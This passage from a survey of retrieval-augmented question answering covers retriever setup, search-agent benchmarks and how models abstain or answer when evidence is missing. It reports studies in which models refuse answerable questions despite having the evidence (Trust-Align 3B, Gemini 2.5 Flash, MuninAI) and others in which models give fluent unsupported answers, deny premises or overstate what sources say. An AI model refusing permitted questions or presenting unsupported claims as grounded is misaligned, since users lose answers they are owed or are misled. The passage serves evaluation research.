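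Long results also leave less space for later searches. In tests by Meng and colleagues with SPLADE-v3 as the retriever, gpt-oss-20b finished 98% of the questions when it received passages, but 82% when it received the openings of whole documents. It reached its length limit before answering the rest.

A builder can therefore raise k until the share of questions with complete evidence stops growing, then run the generator at a few smaller values and keep the smallest that gives equally good supported answers. If that value takes too much compute, a reranker can choose a smaller set from the same long list.

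### Changing only the retriever under a search agent

Chen and colleagues paired several models with two retrievers on the same corpus. They define their citation scores differently from ALCE. Precision is the share of cited documents that annotators had marked as evidence, and recall is the share of the evidence documents that the answer cited. Neither score measures whether a document supports the sentence that cites it.

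| Model and retriever | Accuracy | Evidence found | Searches | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, BM25 | 14.6% | 16.4% | 10.4 | 37.0% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4.1, embeddings | 35.4% | 36.9% | 8.7 | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| o3, BM25 | 49.3% | 56.6% | 25.9 | 86.7% | 51.0% |
| o3, embeddings | 63.5% | 73.2% | 24.0 | 91.8% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5, BM25 | 55.9% | 61.7% | 23.2 | 71.8% | 51.3% |
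| GPT-5, embeddings | 70.1% | 79.0% | 21.7 | 83.4% | 62.3% |

The better retriever improved accuracy and citations with slightly fewer searches. Extra searches by a stronger model only partly made up for BM25's weakness.

However, BM25 was badly set up in this comparison. Hsu and colleagues adjusted its settings for long documents, stored 1,000 results per search and gave the agent separate tools for browsing and reading. GPT-5 then answered 74.6% of questions correctly with BM25, slightly more than with embeddings, and the cost of running all 830 questions fell from $400 to $95. On a sample of 100 questions with GPT-5.4, the new settings alone raised accuracy from 64% to 82%. But the researchers chose the settings using 100 questions from the benchmark, so an operator with a different corpus may gain less. Tuning BM25 is still cheap enough to try before buying a larger embedding model.

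By late 2026, the best systems had nearly solved BrowseComp-Plus. Vuong and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 with three harnesses, the software that runs an agent's searches and controls what text the agent receives. All three used the same passage index. One harness, which summarises the documents that the agent visits, reached 84.7%, and another, with browser-style tools, reached 91.5%. The third, CORE, reached 94.9%. It takes the 300 best passages from an embedding search, reranks them and returns only the most relevant snippet from each of the top ten. Each search with CORE added about 3,400 tokens to the agent's context, compared with 26,300 for the summarising harness. The agent also searched more often with CORE, 17 times per question instead of 4.5, so shorter results only partly explain its higher score.

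Adding CORE's parts one at a time to a smaller agent raised its accuracy from 4.6% without search to 62.6% with embedding search alone, 70.8% with reranking and snippets, and 80.1% with the complete system.

Scores were lower in tests on larger corpora. GPT-5.4 with CORE answered 51.3% of 232 questions about 6 million Wikipedia articles and 68.4% of 57 questions about ClimbMix, a collection of 553 million web documents. The question sets differ, so these scores don't isolate the effect of corpus size.

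Some agents don't use an index. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), the agent searches the files of BrowseComp-Plus with ordinary terminal tools. This avoids errors in embedding and indexing, but searching becomes harder as the number of files grows.

### How much of the score comes from memory

A high score on these benchmarks no longer shows that retrieval supplied the answers. *CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) adapted 423 questions from four benchmarks so that ClimbMix contained evidence for all of them. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered 79% correctly without search and 92% with BM25 search. On the 80 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, it answered 52.5% correctly without search and 85.0% with it, but the documents it found covered only 75.5% of the reasoning steps.

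Retrieval still accounted for nearly all the remaining errors. When the researchers gave GPT-6.1 Sol the supporting documents for the 34 questions it had failed when using search, it answered 32 of them correctly.

Memory also affects how agents search. In *LiveBrowseComp*, more than half of each model's queries contained key information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a search result. Such a guess can shorten the search, but a wrong one can use up many searches. Hsu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 tended to drop a weak guess and return to the clues in the question, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 often kept searching for the same wrong candidate. With the same tools, GPT-5.5 answered 83.1% of the questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 69.8%.

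*LiveBrowseComp* also introduced 335 questions that depend on little-known facts from the preceding 90 days, to test agents where memory can't help. Without search, every model answered fewer than 2% of them. With search, the models scored about 25 to 40 points lower than on the older BrowseComp questions, although people needed similar effort for both sets. Questions about a company's internal files are more like the new set, because models usually can't answer them from memory.

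### When more searching stops helping

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions. About half of the questions could not be answered as asked, because they concerned the unknown future, contained a false assumption or left out necessary details, as in "What is the capital of Georgia?"

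Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable questions, the share of correct abstentions fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounted for more than half of this fall, dropping from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost about 2.5 points on average, and one of them improved slightly. Search therefore harmed abstention only slightly for most of the models, which date from 2024 and 2025.

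The researchers also measured the cost of each correct response, counting a correct abstention as correct:

cost per correct response = Σ (output tokens + 0.25 × input tokens + 500 × searches) / number of correct responses

The weights reflect typical prices. For o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, the researchers varied the maximum number of searches.

| Maximum searches | Correct responses, both kinds of question | Cost per correct response |
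|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4% | 722 |
| 1 | 59.9% | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.9% | 4,661 |
| 9 | 60.8% | 7,490 |
| 19 | 60.1% | 9,120 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the first three searches. After that, accuracy on answerable questions improved little, while abstention kept getting worse. Many of these questions need only one or two facts, so additional searches would keep helping for longer on BrowseComp-Plus, where agents often need 20.

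Even there, an agent can search for too long. In a test by Meng and colleagues, GPT-5.2 averaged 74 searches per question and scored 45.1%. It reached the limit of 100 rounds on 354 of the 830 questions, and these counted as wrong. The same model scored 70.5% with about 13 searches per question when it used the tools and five-minute limit of Hsu and colleagues. Their experiment with GPT-5.4 also suggests that more time adds little accuracy. Extending the limit from five minutes to an hour raised the share of evidence the agent saw from 70.4% to 79.0%, but accuracy only from 82% to 83%.

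The retrieved documents also affect whether a model abstains. Xie and colleagues sorted the unanswerable questions by the documents the models had retrieved. The models correctly abstained on only 16–20% of the questions when every relevant document seemed to support an answer, compared with 89–99% when every one indicated that the question had no answer. Documents indicating that a question has no answer are rare because people seldom write down that something is unknown. An instruction that abstaining is acceptable raised correct abstention from 50.2% to 60.2% across six models and cut the cost per correct response by about a quarter, but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 points.

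These questions have no answer in any corpus, so the study doesn't directly measure how agents behave when a real answer exists but the document containing it is missing.

### Evidence that no search can reach

*LiveBrowseComp* tested that case on BrowseComp-Plus by removing every document marked as evidence from the index. The agents could search as usual, but found only irrelevant or misleading pages. Without search, six models with four attempts at each question found the right answer to 26.1% of the questions on average. With search but no evidence in the index, they found it for 6.2%. MiniMax M2.5 fell the most, from 44.5% to 8.0%.

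The misleading pages may have led the models to give wrong answers to questions they could have answered correctly without them. Some models may also have declined to answer after finding no support. The score counts this as wrong, though it would be the right response for a system that must support its answers. Even the 6.2% had no support in the retrieved text, unless the annotators missed some evidence.

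A system cannot retrieve a document that is in none of the sources it can search, such as the ferry company's email about the longer claim period. Changing the passages, the ranking, the query or the number of searches will not help. Someone has to add the document to the corpus or connect the system to a source that contains it.

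## What models do when the evidence is missing

If the needed document never reaches the context, the generator may decline to answer or answer without it. A fluent wrong answer can look exactly like a correct one, so it matters how often models decline and what they write when they don't.

### Six possible responses

In the video game Minecraft, copper horse armor gives a horse 4 armor points. The game's wiki has covered the item only since July 2025. In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked models how many points the armor gives, but let them search only a March 2025 version of the wiki. The retrieved pages listed leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, but not copper.

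| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Abstain | Gemma 4 31B replied that the context lists only other kinds and that it would need to know whether copper horse armor exists. |
| Answer correctly from memory | A model trained on later versions of the wiki replies "4 points" (hypothetical). |
| Guess | Llama 3.3 70B, answering without retrieval, gave 8 points. |
| Deny the premise | Qwen3 32B stated that the item is not in the game and so provides 0 points. |
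| Substitute a related item | In the same reply, Qwen3 32B offered the 7 points of golden horse armor instead. |
| Answer only the covered part | When a player asks about gold and copper together, a model gives 7 points for gold and adds that the pages don't cover copper (hypothetical). |

The retrieved pages don't support a premise denial, even though it can sound careful. They show only that the wiki had no such entry in March 2025. Similarly, if the ferry company introduced an island pass after the last index update, the system might tell a passenger that there is no such pass. A passenger who holds the pass would notice the mistake, but a program that takes the answer as input might not.

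### Correct answers without sufficient context

Joren and colleagues, who defined sufficient context, also measured how models behave without it. They tested models from 2024, so their percentages don't describe current systems.

The questions came from three datasets. FreshQA had 452 questions whose answers can change over time, with hand-picked web pages as context. MuSiQue had 500 questions with 20 text snippets each, and HotpotQA had 500 with five retrieved passages each. One language model classified each context as sufficient or insufficient, and a model also labelled each response as correct, wrong or an abstention. The table shows how often four models answered correctly, first without sufficient context and then with it.

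| Model | FreshQA | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41% / 89% | 50% / 83% | 49% / 68% |
| GPT-4o | 44% / 89% | 61% / 83% | 60% / 72% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33% / 73% | 40% / 74% | 38% / 67% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 7% / 28% | 10% / 23% | 38% / 64% |

Without sufficient context, the three larger models were right on 33–61% of the questions, roughly the 35–62% in the study's own summary. The researchers read through these correct answers and sorted them into eight types:

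| Why the answer could be right | Example |
|---|---|
| Yes/no question | Is there a total eclipse in the United States this year? |
| Few possible answers | Which of two bands has more members? |
| The model infers a missing link | A question asks who first voiced the star of the game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The context names the voice of Mickey Mouse but doesn't say that the game is about him. |
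| The model adds a fact from memory | The context names a film's actresses, but the question is about a role one of them played on television. |
| The answer takes many steps | The model has to compare lists of cycling races and winners, year by year. |
| Ambiguous question | A question about "a cast member" fits several people, and the model picks the intended one. |
| The model already knew the answer | – |
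| One of the automatic labels was wrong | – |

Memory probably explains most of these cases but not all, because correct answers were still common after the researchers removed the questions a model could answer without context. They didn't count how many answers belonged to each type. In the cycling example, the context may contain all the evidence, which would make it a hard question rather than one with missing evidence.

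Accuracy was much lower on a smaller set of 52 difficult questions whose contexts people had labelled insufficient. Five models answered 8–23% correctly, abstained on 50–73% and answered 15–40% wrongly. How often a model is right without evidence thus depends heavily on the choice of questions.

Joren and colleagues also reported that models abstained less when they received context. The share of questions on which they abstained fell from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. The researchers suggested that any context at all may make a model more confident.

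Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, gave Gemini 1.5 Pro batches of Wikipedia pages that lacked the page marked as relevant. The prompt told the model to write "Answer not found in the given context" in such cases, but it gave a false answer 54.3% of the time. Adding up to eight worked examples, half of them showing a correct refusal, made no significant difference.

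### DeclineCraft: questions that neither source can answer

A clean test of abstention needs questions that neither the corpus nor the model's memory can answer. To create them, Thakur and colleagues let the models search 2,642 wiki pages as they stood on 31 March 2025 and based 300 unanswerable questions on pages that editors created later. The benchmark also has 700 answerable questions based on the searchable pages.

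A language model wrote the questions, a second one checked them against the old pages, and the researchers reviewed all the unanswerable ones by hand. Each question starts with a short scene from the game, such as riding a horse across the plains. The scene leads the retriever to related pages that don't contain enough information to answer the question.

To check whether the models had seen the later pages in training, the researchers also asked the 300 questions without retrieval. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored highest, at 19.8%. Its training data ends in June 2024, so it can't have seen those pages, and its correct answers were probably guesses based on how older items work.

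The study tested 27 models. Thirteen have a thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering, and were tested with it on and off, for a total of 40 configurations. The prompt allowed models to answer from the passages or from memory, with instructions to refuse if neither contained the answer. In the iterative condition, the model judged whether its first five passages were enough and could request up to two more rounds of search.

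| Average over 40 configurations | No retrieval | One retrieval | Iterative retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: abstained | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Unanswerable: denied the premise | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Unanswerable: gave an answer | 50.5% | 29.8% | 36.1% |
| Answerable: attempted | 90.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Answerable: accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

One retrieval significantly raised correct abstention in 38 of the 40 configurations. Iterative retrieval then significantly lowered it in 30, while accuracy hardly changed.

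Extra searching can hurt, as it did on one unanswerable question about the types of a creature called the Sulfur Cube, which has twelve. Without retrieval, gpt-oss-120b invented three types. Given five passages, none of them about the creature, it abstained. After further searches, it found a page on the Magma Cube, treated the two creatures as the same, and listed three sizes of Magma Cube.

The amount of text explains part of the decline. Among 11 models, average correct abstention was 56.8% with five passages, 51.7% with ten and 44.9% with iterative retrieval. Related passages also seem to make models more likely to answer. When the researchers removed the opening scenes, correct abstention rose from 50.9% to 57.4% across ten models. Combining query rewriting with reranking, two remedies for missed evidence, lowered correct abstention from 54.7% to 49.8% across 12 models, though few of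 the differences for individual models were significant. A builder who improves retrieval should therefore retest the system on questions the corpus can't answer.

### Size, release date and training

Larger models gave more accurate answers in DeclineCraft, but they were not clearly better at recognising when evidence was missing. Correct abstention had a correlation of −0.24 with size among the 20 models with public weights, and −0.16 with release date among all 27 models. Neither correlation is statistically significant, but with so few models, the study could easily miss a moderate relationship.

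The result for release date also depends on how one scores premise denials. Thakur and colleagues count them as failures. If denials counted as abstentions, newer models would do significantly better (a correlation of 0.47), because many of them decline to answer by denying that the item exists. The scoring also affects comparisons between particular models. Cohere's Command A abstained on 69.7% of the unanswerable questions and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models on 35.1%, but including denials raises the rates to 72.0% and 73.9%.

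Thinking had a similar effect. Without retrieval, it lowered correct abstention by 14 points on average, and more than half of the lost abstentions became premise denials. With one retrieval, the average effect was close to zero because thinking helped the Qwen3 models about as much as it hurt the others.

The prompt didn't include a warning that the game might contain items newer than the model's knowledge. Adding one might turn many denials into abstentions, but the researchers didn't test this.

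Three small models trained to abstain did so more often, but they also refused many questions they could have answered. Trust-Align 3B abstained correctly on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was trained from. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones, and its accuracy fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Trust-Align was trained to answer only from documents, while DeclineCraft also accepts answers from memory. Still, the retriever had found the right passage for 91% of the answerable questions, so missing evidence can't explain most of the refusals.

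Ordinary models also refuse to answer when they have the evidence. When asked which creature scares off cave spiders, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer, although the top passage contained the answer, armadillos. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a benchmark in Japanese and English, found that the rate of unnecessary refusals differs notably between models.

### Why context lowered abstention in one study and raised it in another

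Context made models abstain less in the study by Joren and colleagues and more in DeclineCraft. The two studies differ in at least four ways:

| | Joren and colleagues | Thakur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions behind the abstention rate | All questions, including those that the context answers | Only questions that the context can't answer |
| Prompt | Use only the search results; declining not mentioned | Use the passages or memory; refuse if neither has the answer |
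| Models | Three from 2024 | 27, mostly from 2025 and 2026 |
| Premise denials | Not a separate category | Counted as failures |

The choice of questions explains much of the fall in Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate. The initial 100% comes from FreshQA, where the context was sufficient for 77.4% of the questions. A model that knew none of the answers and behaved perfectly would have abstained on every question without the context and on 22.6% with it, close to the observed 18.6%. DeclineCraft shows the same effect on its answerable questions, where abstention fell from 9.4% to 2.7% with one retrieval. Joren and colleagues don't name the dataset for the other two models, so this check is possible only for Gemini.

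The starting points also differ. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without context, so its abstention rate could only fall. In DeclineCraft, the average rate without retrieval was 17.1%, so it could rise substantially.

Prompts could account for a difference of this size. On a sample of their questions, Thakur and colleagues gave models one passage per question and a prompt that allowed answers only from the context. Models declined 93–99% of the unanswerable questions. They also declined 33–78% of the answerable ones, compared with 5–19% under the usual prompt, partly because the single passage was the right one for only 46% of those questions. DeclineCraft's prompts may also be a confounder. They suggested the refusal "I do not know the answer" without retrieval and "The provided context does not contain the answer" with it, and a model may be more likely to produce the second.

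The age of the models is a less likely explanation. Llama 3.3 70B, also from 2024, went from 17.7% to 73.7% in DeclineCraft. Scoring doesn't explain the opposite directions either, because one retrieval still raised the average from 49.5% to 70.2% when premise denials counted as abstentions. But scoring does complicate comparisons with other work. For example, Xie and colleagues found that search slightly lowered abstention, but they counted responses that point out a problem with the question as abstentions.

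The two studies don't contradict each other on what models do with insufficient context, since their most comparable figures are close. On the 52 hand-labelled questions with insufficient context, the 2024 models abstained 50–73% of the time, and DeclineCraft's average with one retrieval is 56.4%. It is still unclear how much the prompt contributed, because neither study ran the other's prompt on its own questions.

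The content of the passages also affects whether models abstain. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three small models the same questions with different contexts and told them to abstain if the information was insufficient. When the passages were related to the question but lacked the answer, the models answered at most 1% of the questions. Setiawan then replaced one of those passages with one that had originally contained the correct answer, but changed that answer, for instance by replacing a singer's name with another person's. The models then answered 41.6% of the questions, mostly with the planted name.

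These models could detect when an answer was absent but not when it was false. The instruction to abstain also reduced the share of questions they answered with good passages from 91.7% to 79.3%, and nearly half of the answers they no longer gave had been correct.

### Questions that the context only partly covers

Real questions often have several parts, and the retriever may find evidence for only some of them. A student might ask whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English test score the course requires, and whether an average of 70% is enough. The retrieved text might cover only the first two.

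In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) scored each part of such questions separately. The pilot used five three-part questions, each with six versions of the reference material that covered one, two or all three parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered each of the 30 cases five times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 also judged the answers.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
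| Uncovered parts with an unsupported claim | 71% | 90% |
| The same, after one added instruction | 0% | 6% |
| Covered parts answered with an unsupported addition | 25% | 26% |
| The same, after one added instruction | 2% | 8% |

The added instruction was to answer only from the material and to say when the material didn't cover a part. This removed nearly all the gap-filling, so these models can mostly avoid it, even though they do it at high rates without guidance. The instruction had a small drawback for Llama, which withheld 7% of the parts that the material did cover.

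The remaining errors were harder to spot. The models mostly stopped adding new facts but sometimes made the material sound more definite than it was. For example, "Most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found unsupported additions in 17% and 19% of the covered parts after the instruction, where the first judge had found 2% and 8%. The author labelled 30 parts by hand and agreed with the stronger judge on only 22 of them.

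The pilot covered only two models and 30 cases by one person, so its exact rates mean little. But it also found a problem that affects larger evaluations. On RAGAS, a common automatic measure of faithfulness, all 20 responses in a test scored below full marks, including five that Mohammadi had judged free of unsupported claims. One reason is that RAGAS treats "I don't have that information" as a statement the context should support. A builder who relies on such a score could penalise the system for admitting that it lacks information.

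### Removing the right answer

A model with a high abstention rate may just decline often, whatever the question. To test whether models abstain more when the correct answer is missing, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave models two versions of 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. The first version offered the correct answer, three wrong ones and the option "I abstain from answering". The second replaced the correct answer with a fourth wrong one and kept the option to abstain. Eight models from 2026 answered each version three times, without retrieval.

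| Model | Abstained, correct answer present | Abstained, correct answer removed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | +11.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | +2.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | +6.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | +10.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | +3.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | +2.6 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | +1.9 |
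| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | +1.5 |

Results differed far more between models than between the two versions. The average change between versions was 5.05 points, and only the changes for ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

The benchmark counts every abstention in the first version as an error, which is harsh when a model can't identify the correct answer. ChatGPT Astra's published scores imply that it chose the correct answer on about 34% of the questions and was right roughly nine times out of ten when it answered. Its frequent abstentions therefore look more like caution than failure. But when the correct answer was missing, its abstention rate rose by only 11 points, so on many of those questions it must have chosen a wrong answer rather than abstaining.

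Picking an answer from a list differs from writing one based on passages, and no Arctic expert checked the questions. Builders of retrieval systems can still use the design by running each test question twice, once with the needed passage and once with a related passage in its place, and comparing the abstention rates. If the two rates are similar, the model isn't responding to the evidence, even if it abstains often.

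### Whether a correct answer from memory is a success

A model that refuses whenever the evidence is missing loses some correct answers. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant, compared models that received only the question with models that also received five retrieved abstracts. With the abstracts, the abstention rate rose from 22.6% to 74.9% of queries for Qwen3.6 and from 4.0% to 49.8% for Qwen3.8. The models declined when the abstracts lacked the requested value, even on some queries they had answered correctly from memory when given only the question, and retrieval lowered the system's accuracy.

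von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, separate two kinds of success. The task succeeds if the user gets a correct answer. The generator succeeds if it answers correctly when the evidence is there and abstains when it is not. By the second standard, a correct answer from memory is a failure.

They tested three small models on questions that people had typed into Google. With the same embedding search, the models were almost equally accurate, at about 24%, but the generator succeeded in 16% of cases for Apertus, 41% for Gemma 3 and 50% for Qwen3.5. Their published rates give the following counts per 1,000 questions, of which the retriever found the marked evidence for 347:

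| Per 1,000 questions | Apertus 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, evidence retrieved | 139 | 165 | 161 |
| Correct, evidence missing | 101 | 77 | 81 |
| Wrong, evidence missing | 527 | 326 | 237 |
| Abstained, evidence missing | 25 | 249 | 335 |

Without the evidence, Apertus gave about five wrong answers for every correct one, and Qwen3.5 about three. The scoring required an exact match with the reference answer and counted only one passage per question as evidence, so some answers marked wrong were probably right, and some evidence counted as missing may have been in another passage. Still, a user who sees only the answers can't tell the 101 correct ones from the 527 others.

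Whether those 101 answers count as successes depends on what the system is meant to do. For a general assistant, they are useful, which is why DeclineCraft accepts answers from memory. For a ferry company's help page that is meant to answer from the company's current conditions, they are correct but unsupported. An evaluator can leave the question open by reporting correct answers with retrieved evidence separately from those without it, alongside the number of wrong answers that came with them.

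## Deciding whether to answer, search again or abstain

Generators often answer without enough evidence, so a system needs its own way to judge the retrieved passages. It has to estimate how likely a good answer is and weigh that against the harm of a bad one.

### Why a similarity score is not enough

As Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) point out in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, a semantic search returns its best k passages even if nothing in the corpus answers the question. It has no equivalent of the miss that a web cache reports when it doesn't hold the requested page.

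A high retrieval score isn't enough to justify answering either, because it mostly reflects the topic. In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) give the example of a question about which laboratory contained the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining that a 404 error can result from a mistyped address is close to the question in topic and wording, but it doesn't include the laboratory's name.

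*Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) uses the distribution of retrieval scores across the results to predict whether the passages contain the answers. This takes less than a millisecond and doesn't require calling a language model, so it could work as a first filter. But two sets of passages can have the same scores even when only one of them contains the needed fact.

### Telling the generator to abstain

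The simplest remedy is an instruction in the prompt. Chen, Hua and Xiao told 12 generators, ranging from 135 million to 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The researchers tested each generator on 300 questions with sufficient evidence and 300 without. The table shows the results for six of the generators.

| Generator | Answered without sufficient evidence | Refused despite sufficient evidence |
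|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 99.3% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 53.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 61.3% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.7% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 48.7% | 11.7% |
| Phi-4 | 40.0% | 18.3% |

Even the most cautious generator, Phi-4, answered 40.0% of the questions it should have declined, but Setiawan's small models almost never answered when the evidence was missing.

The type of missing evidence may explain much of the difference. Setiawan removed all the correct passages, whereas the other test often left some of the evidence in place or paired a question with a passage that almost answered it. Setiawan also required the models to fill in a field with "answer" or "abstain", which may have made abstaining more likely. Neither study tested the largest commercial models as generators.

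### Asking a separate model about the context

Another option is to have a model judge the passages before the generator answers. Joren and colleagues built such a rater by prompting Gemini 1.5 Pro. The prompt contains the question, the passages, the date and one worked example. The model then takes four steps:

1. It lists the smaller questions that someone would have to settle to reach an answer, including any hidden assumptions and arithmetic.
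2. It answers each of them from the passages.
3. It explains whether the passages are sufficient.
4. It outputs 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient.

The rater needs no reference answer, so it can run in a deployed system. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. The errors, about eight in total, were split evenly between insufficient contexts it labeled sufficient and sufficient contexts it labeled insufficient. Because there were so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 87% to 96%. Without the worked example, accuracy was 87%.

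FLAMe, a smaller model with 24 billion parameters, reached 87.8%. It could read only short inputs, so the researchers split each context into pieces of 1,600 tokens and counted the context as sufficient if any piece was. This method can miss evidence spread over several pieces.

### Combining the verdict with the model's confidence

A system could abstain whenever FLAMe rates the retrieved context insufficient, but it would withhold the correct answers that models give without sufficient context. Joren and colleagues therefore combined FLAMe's rating with the generator's confidence in its answer.

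To measure the confidence of Gemma 2 27B, an open model, they sampled 20 answers per question and asked the model five times whether an answer was correct. So many calls would be expensive with commercial models, so they asked those models for their two most likely answers and a probability for each.

A logistic regression then estimated the chance of a wrong answer:

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁S + b₂C))

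Here S is 1 if the rater judged the context sufficient and 0 otherwise, C is the model's confidence, and the three weights b come from questions with known answers. The system abstains when the estimated risk exceeds a set limit. Lowering that limit reduces coverage, the share of questions the system answers, but usually raises selective accuracy, the share of those answers that are correct.

On HotpotQA, adding the verdict to confidence raised Gemma's selective accuracy by more than 10 points at the strictest settings, compared with using confidence alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained more than 5 points at around 70% coverage. On MuSiQue, the regression gave the verdict a weight of zero. Gemma was right only 18.4% of the time on that dataset, and knowing that the evidence is there helps little when the generator rarely uses it well.

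### RINSE: three readings of the evidence

Calling a large model for every question is slow and expensive. RINSE, a method Chen, Hua and Xiao published in September 2026, runs on a single graphics processor and generates no text. It scores each set of passages based on three readings.

To work out how many days are left to claim a refund for cancelled sailing F204, for example, a model needs both the sailing's date and the 60-day clause.

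- **Coverage.** RINSE cuts the question into short overlapping fragments and finds the passage that best matches each one, using shared words and a small reranker. If no passage mentions F204, the fragments containing it match poorly.
- **Answer span.** A small model looks in each passage for a stretch of text that could be the answer. Its score is how strongly it prefers the best candidate to the option "no answer". A page on luggage should score low.
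- **Cross-passage reading.** A language model with 1.5 billion parameters reads the question together with the five best passages. RINSE takes the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, and measures how far it lies in the direction that separated sufficient from insufficient contexts in training.

These scores tend to rise with the number of passages, because a larger set has more chances of a good match. RINSE therefore subtracts the score expected for a set of that size and puts the three results on a common scale before adding them:

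score = Σ (h − c(n) − μ) / σ

For each reading, h is the raw score, c(n) is the correction for a set of n passages, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the corrected scores in the training data.

Each method scored pairs of records, one sufficient and one insufficient, and the test measured how often the sufficient one scored higher. A tie counted as half, so guessing gives 0.5. Across six datasets, RINSE averaged 0.837. OpenAI's frontier model GPT-6 Luna averaged 0.784 with the prompt from Joren and colleagues, and the best earlier method averaged 0.746.

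The comparison puts GPT-6 Luna at a disadvantage because it could output only 1 or 0. It gave both records the same label in 26–57% of pairs, depending on the dataset. These figures imply that it ordered roughly 88% or more of the other pairs correctly. It might have done better with a graded score. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 0.540 to 0.664 when the researchers shortened the prompt and compared its probabilities for "yes" and "no" instead of asking it for a label.

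The researchers also tested RINSE on real search results, using pairs in which only one of two retrievers had found all the marked passages. RINSE scored 0.813 and GPT-6 Luna 0.800, while the other local methods reached at most 0.674. RINSE did worst on SQuAD 2.0, where people wrote unanswerable questions that closely resemble answerable ones. It scored 0.684 there, compared with 0.799 for GPT-6 Luna.

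The four methods that judge a finished answer scored between 0.503 and 0.520 on NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news events. This was barely better than guessing, because the small generator was about as confident with insufficient evidence as with sufficient evidence.

### Test sets with shortcuts

A detector can score well without judging sufficiency if sufficient and insufficient contexts also differ in some simpler way. On SQuAD 2.0, counting how many of the question's words occur in the passage separates answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly (0.993). The same count scores only 0.573 at separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones that people wrote about the same passage.

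The way a researcher removes evidence can also reveal the label. Deleting a passage makes the set smaller, and a random replacement usually shares few words with the question. In IIRC, one of the six datasets, the number of passages alone scored 0.891. In the HotpotQA test, the word coverage of the least relevant passage scored 0.941, higher than RINSE.

To see how much such shortcuts mattered, Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on pairs that matched in one respect.

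| Dataset and what the pairs had in common | RINSE, all pairs | RINSE, matched pairs | GPT-6 Luna, all pairs | GPT-6 Luna, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, lowest word coverage | 0.853 | 0.776 | 0.764 | 0.709 |
| IIRC, number of passages | 0.926 | 0.773 | 0.813 | 0.774 |
| NeoQA, number of supporting passages | 0.773 | 0.644 | 0.676 | 0.567 |
| MuSiQue, answer text present in both | 0.813 | 0.835 | 0.788 | 0.730 |

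When both sides have the same number of passages, RINSE keeps its lead on three datasets but loses it on IIRC, so part of its average score may come from shortcuts. The matched pairs may also be harder for other reasons, since GPT-6 Luna's scores fell too.

Unrelated passages make a test too easy in the same way. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), the refusal rate was 95.0% when the passages were random, because they were obviously off topic. A more realistic test uses the system's own failed searches, with people labelling which contexts are sufficient.

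### When answering is worth the risk

Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs c, and abstaining is worth 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected value is

p − (1 − p)c

This is positive when p > c / (1 + c). *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) scores answers with c = 1, so answering is worthwhile when p is above one half. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 0.8.

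Now suppose a detector puts the chance of sufficient context at 0.6. The generator is right 90% of the time with sufficient context and 40% of the time without it. Then

p = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70

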